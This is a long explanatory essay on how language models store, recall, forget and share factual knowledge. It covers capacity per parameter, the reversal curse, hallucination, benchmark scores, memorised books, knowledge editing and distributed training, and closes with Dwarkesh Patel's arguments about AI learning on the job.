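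Either figure is small compared with the 16 bits that each weight usually takes up on disk, and most of those bits add little or nothing to what the model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits lost almost no knowledge, though rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 bits to 32, which raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

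The vocabulary list takes up very little of this space. Suppose a model already knows 50,000 Hungarian words and only has to learn which one answers each of 5,000 questions. Picking one word out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the list takes about 78,000 bits. The earlier figure of 30 bits per word was for a learner who also had to learn the spelling. At 2 bits per parameter, the list needs about 39,000 parameters, or one in every 26 million in a trillion-parameter model.

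*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) contains a proof of the smallest number of weights that could do the job. There are 50,000^5,000 possible lists of answers. A network with *W* weights of *b* bits each has 2^(*bW*) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for each list, so:

*b* × *W* ≥ 5,000 × log₂(50,000)

With 16-bit weights, *W* must be at least about 4,900. Trained models need about eight times that many, but the waste hardly matters at this scale.

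### How much repetition it takes

Facts take up little space in a language model's weights, but storing them takes a lot of training. At 1,000 exposures per word, the program has to show the model five million vocabulary pairs. Nielsen estimates that a person using flashcards can remember a word for 20 years with 33 to 50 reviews.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives similar numbers for more natural training. The researchers mixed invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Since these questions test only recognition, recall might need more exposures.

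These were small models, and Allen-Zhu and Li had filled theirs close to capacity. A large model with spare capacity probably needs fewer exposures. Karpathy's random strings took only one or two passes to memorize, although reciting a string straight after training is different from answering questions about it after months of further training.

How many facts a model stores also depends on the rest of its training text. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as one trained without the junk. Raising the number of exposures to 1,000 nearly made up the difference. Without extra exposures, putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. In real training text, the name of a reliable website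 on a page is a similar marker.

### Rare facts

Developers train models on whatever people have written, which mentions Paris constantly and most villages hardly ever, so many facts appear fewer than 1,000 times. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models trained further on documents about particular places and people still learned little or nothing about those that had rarely appeared in their earlier training.

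Larger models can recall more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) describes asking new models for years about a computer-security contest at his university whose puzzles have odd Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew of the contest but made up the titles. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name puzzles from multiple consecutive years.

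Li then wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Every tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. This makes sense if reasoning relies on rules that can be compressed, while arbitrary facts such as dates can't be. Even the largest model could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

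Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This favours the pattern he found and may make it look neater than it is. But the pattern agrees with the capacity experiments, where storage also grew with the number of parameters.

### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. Then they took the passage away and asked four questions about the fact, two in each direction.

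Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. The gap between well-known and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 for recall. When the models could write out reasoning before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to remembering a word on the tip of one's tongue after some effort.

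Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but had to answer all four questions correctly for it to count as known. And the facts were obscure only by the standards of Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training. Li's little-cited computer scientists are a harder case, and many facts about them may be missing from the weights.

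Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on how the training text worded it. Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier work that a model trained on a single fixed biography of each person could recite the biography but answer almost no questions about it. Rewriting each biography in many ways solved this without reducing the model's capacity.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned that the Hungarian for *library* is *könyvtár* may be unable to translate *könyvtár* into English. Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on sentences that began with her name could give the title when prompted with her name, but could not give her name when prompted with the title.

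The models seem to have learned the relationship but still fail when a question reverses the order of the names. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented families. After training on the sentence that A was the father of B, a model could often answer that the son of A was B, although that sentence was not in its training data. Both sentences mention A first, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply when the question started from B and the answer was A.

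*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the reversal curse mathematically for a simplified model. The model has separate weights for getting from the first item to the second and for getting back. Training on sentences in one order strengthens only the weights for that order. The others stay at zero because predicting the next word never requires them.

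*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models given ordinary next-word training still answered almost no reversed questions correctly. Training them to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities and 17% on comparisons between nonsense words. An older type of model, built to fill in missing words, scored 86% and 60%. Both methods worked only if training sometimes hid the item that the reversed question asked for. Measurements inside the networks suggested that the models had learned a second entry for the reverse direction, much as an English and Hungarian dictionary has a separate half for each direction.

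In practice, large models get many reversed questions right, probably because text on the internet mentions well-known facts in both orders. Zhu and colleagues found that training on both orders reduced the problem. But the models that Calderon and colleagues tested still did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, even though they did equally well on both when picking the answer from several options. For the vocabulary list, the developer can train on every pair in both directions, which takes another 78,000 bits and five million more exposures.

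People have some of the same trouble. For example, someone may understand a foreign word when they read it but be unable to think of it when they want to say it. A search program doesn't have this trouble, because it can search either column of a file.

### Why models give wrong answers confidently

When a language model lacks a fact, it will often produce something plausible and false, which researchers call a hallucination, whereas a search program that can't find an entry returns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a leading model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

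"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary training leads models to make false statements. A model that produced only true statements could be used to tell true statements from false ones, since it would give the true ones a much higher probability. So wherever a model can't tell true from false, it must sometimes produce falsehoods. Its rate of false statements is roughly at least twice its error rate on a true-or-false test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn. But there is no pattern to people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned a particular birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364.

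The argument also gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a naturalist can estimate how many species she has yet to see from the number she has seen only once. If many facts appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all.

This minimum error rate applies to models that imitate their training text well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and developers can move a model in that direction with further training. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with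 models that guess.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from October 2026, removes this incentive to guess by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A guess then raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

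Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that it declined, or only partly answered, the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. That rate and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. It therefore recalled less than Claude Fable 5.1, but was much less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't give the right one.

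Developers have reduced guessing quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the lowest hallucination rate as 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times as high. In version 1.1 the lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can have a low rate and still know little. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the earlier version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model.

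Recall has also improved. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the best accuracy on the earlier version was 57%, by GPT-5.5. In September, the best was 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on version 1.1 aren't directly comparable with these because it dropped questions that had become too easy.

SimpleQA Verified is a test of 1,000 short questions, many of them about dates, people and numbers, which models must answer without searching. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and the average share of questions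 they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues complain about, but it is a sensible way to find out what a model has stored.

None of these percentages is the share of all facts that a model knows. Both tests were designed to include questions that good models get wrong. Few people could answer many of the questions without looking anything up, though a file of the right answers would score 100%.

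### Whole books in the weights

Despite these gaps, some models can reproduce very long texts almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. At small intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right will complete all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

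Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. The same researchers recall in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that, given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. Very few people could learn a novel by heart, and the model did so without anyone setting out to teach it.

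Commercial models hold long passages too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted nearly exact passages of the same book as long as 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. They extracted only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, or about 3,700 words. These figures are minimums, since a model may hold passages that the researchers failed to extract.

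Exact matching also misses text that a model remembers with small mistakes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. A reader might call that a perfect memory, but a phone number or date with one wrong digit is useless.

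A model cannot hold all of its training text in this way. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that. When they trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their weights were full, then started to replace those passages with general patterns that also helped with new text. The famous books are probably exceptions because they are copied and quoted so often online.

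### The storage claim for weights

The storage claim is well supported as to the quantity of facts that weights can hold. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold two trillion bits, about 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person. That is close to Hinton's "thousands of times", although no real model reaches this limit, because most facts come up too rarely in training and some weights have to hold grammar and methods of reasoning.

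The case for a machine advantage is weaker for recall. A good model in late 2026 can answer far more factual questions than any person, but it misses many obscure ones, and its success may depend on the wording or direction of the question. Its owner can copy the weights exactly, but the copy will have the same faults.

Putting facts into the weights also takes much more computation than saving a file. In one of their larger experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used 64 graphics chips for 8.5 days to train a model on ten million biographies with 1,000 exposures each, which is 4.7 seconds of one chip's time per biography. At the same rate, 5,000 entries would take one chip about six and a half hours, against the Hungarian learner's 333 hours. That makes the model about 50 times faster than the learner, whereas copying the file was six billion times faster than the learner. A larger model would need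 more computation for each exposure, though perhaps fewer exposures. If the owner only needs the 5,000 answers to be right, it makes more sense to keep the file and let the model read it.

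## Whether new knowledge can be loaded into a machine and shared among its copies

Sending a file or a finished model to a thousand machines is easy. The argument that copying will help machines overtake people also depends on being able to add facts to a model without damaging it and to combine what separate copies have learned, both of which are harder.

### Copying a trained model

Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, so its file is 140 gigabytes. The largest model in Bojie Li's tests of obscure knowledge, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up 3.2 terabytes at the same precision. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second as fairly easy to get between existing data centres. At 5 gigabits a second, the smaller model takes less than four minutes to transfer and the larger one about 85 minutes.

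Running the copy costs more than sending it, because the recipient needs 40 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold 3.2 terabytes of weights.

Loading a set of weights also replaces the weights already there. Suppose one copy of a model has spent a month learning Hungarian and another has spent it learning German. If the owner loads the second copy's weights onto the first copy's machine, that machine gains the German and loses the Hungarian.

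### Four ways to add facts

The simplest way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the context window. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. With the relevant fact in its prompt, a small model gave acceptable answers to 91% of the questions under lenient marking, compared with 4% without it.

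But text takes up far more memory while a model is reading it than it does on disk. At ten tokens per pair, the Hungarian list comes to 50,000 tokens. At Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token, the list needs 16 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 200 kilobytes on disk.

Retrieval needs less storage, since twenty vocabulary pairs would take only about 64 megabytes. Every copy of the model can also find a new entry as soon as someone adds it to the store. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that keeps new facts in a network of linked entries outside the model. Adding a fact can't make the model forget anything, because its weights never change. The weak point is the search, which could miss a connection like the one between the floods and Mrs Szabó's drive.

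Fine-tuning removes the need for a search, but it takes far more computation and can damage what the model already knows.

Direct editing also changes the weights, but without training. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, with which they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated one layer of the network as a table that turns one pattern of numbers into another. Call the table *W*, the pattern for the Eiffel Tower *k*, and the output that leads to "Rome" *v*. A simplified form of their edit is:

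new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new table turns *k* into exactly *v*. It also changes the output for any other pattern *q* that overlaps with *k*. If *k*ᵀ*q* is 30% of *k*ᵀ*k*, the output for *q* changes by 30% of the correction. An edit to *library* could therefore change the output for *bookshop*, because the two words probably produce similar patterns. The full method reduces such side effects by allowing for the patterns that are common in ordinary text.

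Meng's group later edited up to 10,000 facts at once. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update what followed from the new fact. For example, a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give its country as France. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited many times in sequence gradually lost earlier edits and other knowledge, then suddenly stopped working properly.

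| Method | Cost | How long the fact lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Memory and computation each time the model reads the text | Until the conversation ends | Long texts are expensive, and the model may overlook a fact |
| Retrieval | Small for each question | Until someone changes the store | The search may miss the right entry |
| Fine-tuning | Many training steps for each fact | Until later training weakens it | The model may lose older facts |
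| Direct editing | A short calculation for each fact | Until later edits or training weaken it | Related facts may not change, and many edits damage the model |

For a list of facts, retrieval is clearly the best of the four. Storing new knowledge in the weights makes more sense when it has to affect how a model handles everything else, as a translator's feel for Hungarian does.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

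Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the damage from fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on new facts. They first sorted thousands of questions by whether the model already knew the answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the fact as unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

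The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already had. After five to ten passes through the training set, it had usually learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had not reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned all the unknown ones, and its accuracy had fallen. A version trained only on unknown facts then answered 26% of the test questions correctly, down from 38% at the earlier stopping point. Its accuracy on facts that the original model had always got right fell from 96% to 56%.

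A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is known and the model has learned only that half, the formula gives 40.6%. Once the model has learned the unknown half too, the formula gives 36.4%. So each new fact the model learned made its other answers slightly worse.

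One likely reason is that the training also changes answers to questions it shouldn't affect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned *könyvtár* might produce it when someone asks for the Hungarian for *museum*.

PaLM 2-S is an old model, and Gekhman and colleagues taught it each set of facts all at once. A machine that learns while it works has to learn one thing after another. Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks do this badly, and they call the problem catastrophic forgetting. A classic example is the small network that lost what it had learned about other animals when it learned about the penguin.

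O'Neill and colleagues looked for the same problem in current language models. They taught 20 invented facts to a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Each round of training used material about only one fact and started from the previous round's weights. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model about the first 19.

The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each round had only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when each round had used 24 varied examples. These included rewordings of the fact, questions about it, consequences of it, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The varied examples also made a new fact more useful straight after training. A model that had seen only repetitions could often state that Zorvathine melts in the cold, but failed to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

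Teaching a fact well did not protect it from later training. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the method for each part independently:

| First fact taught by | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9% | 48% |
| Varied examples | 8% | 44% |

The percentages are the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly. That share depended enormously on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the model later facts, while how they had taught the first one made no clear difference. The owner of a model therefore can't make it remember an important fact permanently, because every later round of training affects whether the model retains it.

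The researchers also tried to keep the rounds from interfering with one another by making each set of weight changes point in a direction nearly unrelated to the earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between changes, but accuracy on the harder questions was 47% with the method and 44% without it, too small a gap to show an improvement.

Some of the forgotten facts left traces. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the log-probability it gave to a plain statement of that fact typically kept 69% of its increase from training. Ebbinghaus found similar traces in his own memory when he measured savings, the reduction in time needed to relearn material.

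These experiments are a hard test because the models were small, most of the invented facts contradicted something the models had already learned, as the penguin did, and the rounds included no old material. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing even a small share of old training data into the new greatly reduces forgetting. *DYNA* lists this method, replay, among the standard remedies, along with penalties for changing the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The hippocampus seems to do roughly the same thing as replay for the rest of the brain. Replay works for a developer who has kept the old training text, but each update is then a substantial training run. Adding a new field of knowledge to a model this way still takes billions of tokens.

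Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so he has an interest in the answer. The version he and his colleagues published in 2024 resets a few little-used units at a time. They designed it for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting.

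### Averaging two copies

Merging what several copies have learned adds a further difficulty, which a very small network can illustrate. Suppose the network has one weight, *w*, and answers every question by multiplying the input by *w*. Two copies start with *w* = 1. Copy A has one training example, with input 1 and right answer 3. Copy B has another, with input 2 and right answer 4. Each training step changes the weight by:

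0.1 × (right answer − network's answer) × input

Copy A outputs 1, so its change is 0.1 × (3 − 1) × 1, or 0.2. Copy B outputs 2, so its change is 0.1 × (4 − 2) × 2, or 0.4. The average change is 0.3, and both copies set *w* to 1.3. A single model trained on both examples would average the same two changes and also reach 1.3.

The copies could also train separately for longer before they average:

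| Training steps | Copy A | Copy B | Average of A and B | One model with both examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.525 |
| Very many | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

After one step, the average is exactly right. After two, it is slightly off because each copy calculated its second change from a weight the other copy had not influenced. Eventually, each copy fits its own example perfectly, and their average is far from 2.2, the value that fits both examples best.

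Networks with several layers have a worse problem, because averaging the weights of two correct copies can produce a network that is wrong. Suppose a network should multiply its input by 4, and does so by multiplying by one weight and then by another. Copy A ends up with weights of 1 and 4, and copy B with 4 and 1. Both are correct, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25.

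The error almost disappears if the copies have stayed close together. With weights of 1.9 and 2.1 in one copy and 2.1 and 1.9 in the other, each multiplies the input by 3.99, and their average multiplies it by 4. Copies tend to stay close if they start out identical and are synchronised frequently. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that closeness can last through a round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the same model several times with different settings, and averaging the resulting weights often produced a model more accurate than the best single version. But all their versions had learned the same task. Copies learning different tasks may need opposite changes to the same weight, which cancel out when averaged.

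### How little the copies need to exchange

Synchronising after every step is simple but requires very fast connections, because the copies may exchange changes to billions of weights several times a minute. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each copy train alone for a number of steps before the copies average their changes. It applies the average with momentum, so each update includes part of the previous ones and the weights move faster when successive updates point in a similar direction. Using momentum works much better than plain averaging, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

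In Douillard and colleagues' own version, the copies don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects the weights from whichever copies are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more text. A copy that breaks down can rejoin later. The researchers used eight groups of chips, each training its own copy, and synchronised each weight once every 24 steps. At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the resulting models did about as well as conventionally trained ones.

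Because these systems exchange less data, they also provide a test of whether the number of bits that copies exchange measures how much they learn from each other. Douillard reports that, in a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second where conventional training needed 198. Models trained in the two ways scored 64.1% and 64.4% on a set of benchmarks, so cutting the traffic by a factor of about 236 barely changed the scores.

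*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which two machines train a language model together. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Method | Data exchanged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step | 200,000 GB | 34.13 |
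| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 94 GB | 35.35 |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 23.6 GB | 36.37 |
| A variant that sends less, every 128 steps | 6.7 GB | 35.48 |

The variant in the last row exchanged about 30,000 times less data than the method in the first, and its perplexity was 4% higher. The first row may not be strictly comparable with the others, because DiLoCo's synchronising 128 times less often explains only part of the drop from 200,000 GB to 94 GB. But the variant also used 14 times less data than DiLoCo with the same interval, and the result was almost the same. With four machines, DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronising at every step.

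Most of the bits in ordinary synchronisation therefore carry very little knowledge, so Hinton's count of bits greatly exaggerates how much more the machines learn from each exchange. But the results also help his case, because the copies' owner can spread them across a continent if they need to exchange so little. Douillard and his colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

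These results don't show that copies can do separate jobs for a year and then merge. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that the copies in such training all have the same goal, usually to predict the next word, and that each works on a separate part of the same dataset. The benchmarks that Douillard and colleagues used mostly cover school science, common sense and reading documents, so they can't show whether a fact that only one of the eight copies saw ever reached the other seven. Averaging the copies would have diluted the change that the fact made in that one copy.

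### Patel's two arguments

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy about the cognitive core, has argued that shared learning will make AI enormously powerful, and that current AI is much less useful than it looks because it lacks this.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025, Dwarkesh Patel imagined companies whose workers and managers are all copies of AI systems as capable as people. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer, including the judgement and unwritten knowledge that a new employee takes years to acquire. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. A central model of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would send out specialised copies and take back what each had learned. Patel did not think this had to rely on averaging, since the copies might write summaries, exchange their internal patterns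 of numbers directly, or have particular insights written into the central model's weights.

Patel drew on Henrich's work on how groups innovate. He expected such firms to have far more minds than any human company and to lose no knowledge when one mind taught another. He also expected them to still need markets to correct them, because a firm that plans everything internally can drift away from what its customers want. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

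In June, in another essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he explained why nothing of the kind was close. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated their work five out of ten, and the main problem was that it never improved. A human editor notices what the audience likes and keeps getting better for months. A model might learn his taste halfway through a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

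Patel compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play from them. A vocabulary list could be taught this way, because facts can be written down. The comparison applies to skills and to the many small preferences that a good editor couldn't list if asked.

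Patel thought that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. But he expected dramatic change once that happened, because the copies could combine what they learned, and one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. The June essay was about this ability to learn on the job, which was missing from the January essay.

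Some who replied to Patel thought he had overstated the obstacle. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that ordinary fine-tuning with a little trial-and-error training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to do. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that both were improving. Another commenter, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that AI researchers could invent a learning method that needs far less data.

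In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on unsuccessfully for most of a century. He now expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years and to arrive in stages, with rival companies copying each advance. He also described a possible way to pool knowledge, in which specialised copies would go out to do jobs and a "hive mind" model would then train on what they had all learned.

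He expected the returns to shrink as copies were added. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth might see nothing new. The rate depends on how rare the important lessons are. If a lesson turns up in one job in a thousand, a thousand copies doing one job each have a 63% chance of meeting it, and a second thousand raises that only to 86%. If it turns up in one job in a million, a thousand copies have a 0.1% chance and a million copies have 63%. A reader made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, arguing that in fields such as AI research even the billionth copy would see something important. Pooling should therefore help most in work where rare cases matter.

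By 2026 Patel had described in more detail how such learning might work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued that larger context windows would not be enough, because the data they hold grows with every token and nobody can keep adding to it for millions of users, so what a model learns in a session has to be compressed into its weights. He favoured training the original model, without showing it the session, to make the same predictions as the model that has been through it. He sketched a system for the end of 2027 that works alongside a user for a week and, if the user approves, trains on what it has learned.

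O'Neill and colleagues tested methods of this kind on their invented facts. The teacher had the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to match the teacher without seeing the fact. After 20 facts, the student correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about the earlier ones when it trained on its own answers, and 13% when it trained on the teacher's. Direct fine-tuning on varied examples had reached 46%. This is a poor result for a method meant to make learning last. It is weaker evidence about skills, Patel's main concern, because an invented fact about a metal gives a model little chance to improve its general approach.

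### What deployed systems share

The OhmyNews critic's claim that models in use don't learn from their users in real time is still mostly true in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as a good thing for now, because if a model learned from every user, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

Many systems save notes about the user or the project and put them in the context window of a later conversation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) compares these notes to the summary that a model writes when its context window fills up and it has to continue in a fresh one. Any number of copies can read the same notes, so sharing them is as easy as sharing a file, but using them well is harder. The essay describes leaving a note about apples where two models would see it. Claude ignored the note when it was irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

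Summaries also lose information. Patel recalled that the programming tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out why they made it. A better summary would have prevented that mistake, but no one can tell in advance which reasons will matter later.

Some companies retrain models on what users do. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The model behind it handles more than 400 million requests a day and keeps training on which suggestions people accept. Every copy then shares what the model has learned, but all those requests train it at one task. One person's sessions provide too little data for present training methods to teach a model different things for different users, and Patel knew of no system that learned this way.

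Most research effort is also going into storing new knowledge as text rather than in a model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing what is in the context window. This is sensible for facts, which keep their content when written down. However, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought learning in the weights closer than most people assume.

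### Shared mistakes and private knowledge

Copies of a model share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Suppose three translators each get a certain kind of sentence wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. A client who accepts only translations that at least two of them agree on will accept a wrong one for at most 2.8% of such sentences. If the three translators are copies that have learned the same wrong rule, they will all be wrong on the same 10%, and the client gains nothing by asking all three.

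Copies of a language model may still answer the same question differently, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Comparing their answers can catch an occasional error, but not one that the copies make consistently. People trained at different schools by different teachers are less likely to share such an error.

A thousand copies of one model are also less likely to include an outstanding individual, because they are all about equally good. Patel points out that people vary hugely in how much they contribute to skilled work, and that a small number at the top produce much of the value. Having equally good copies is a great advantage once the model is better than the best person, but until then a company may get more from one exceptional employee.

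Corrections spread to every copy as easily as errors do. A developer who finds the wrong rule can fix it once and send out the new weights, whereas a thousand human translators would each have to unlearn it. But each update also puts every copy at risk, and the experiments on fine-tuning show that a change meant to add one fact can damage many others.

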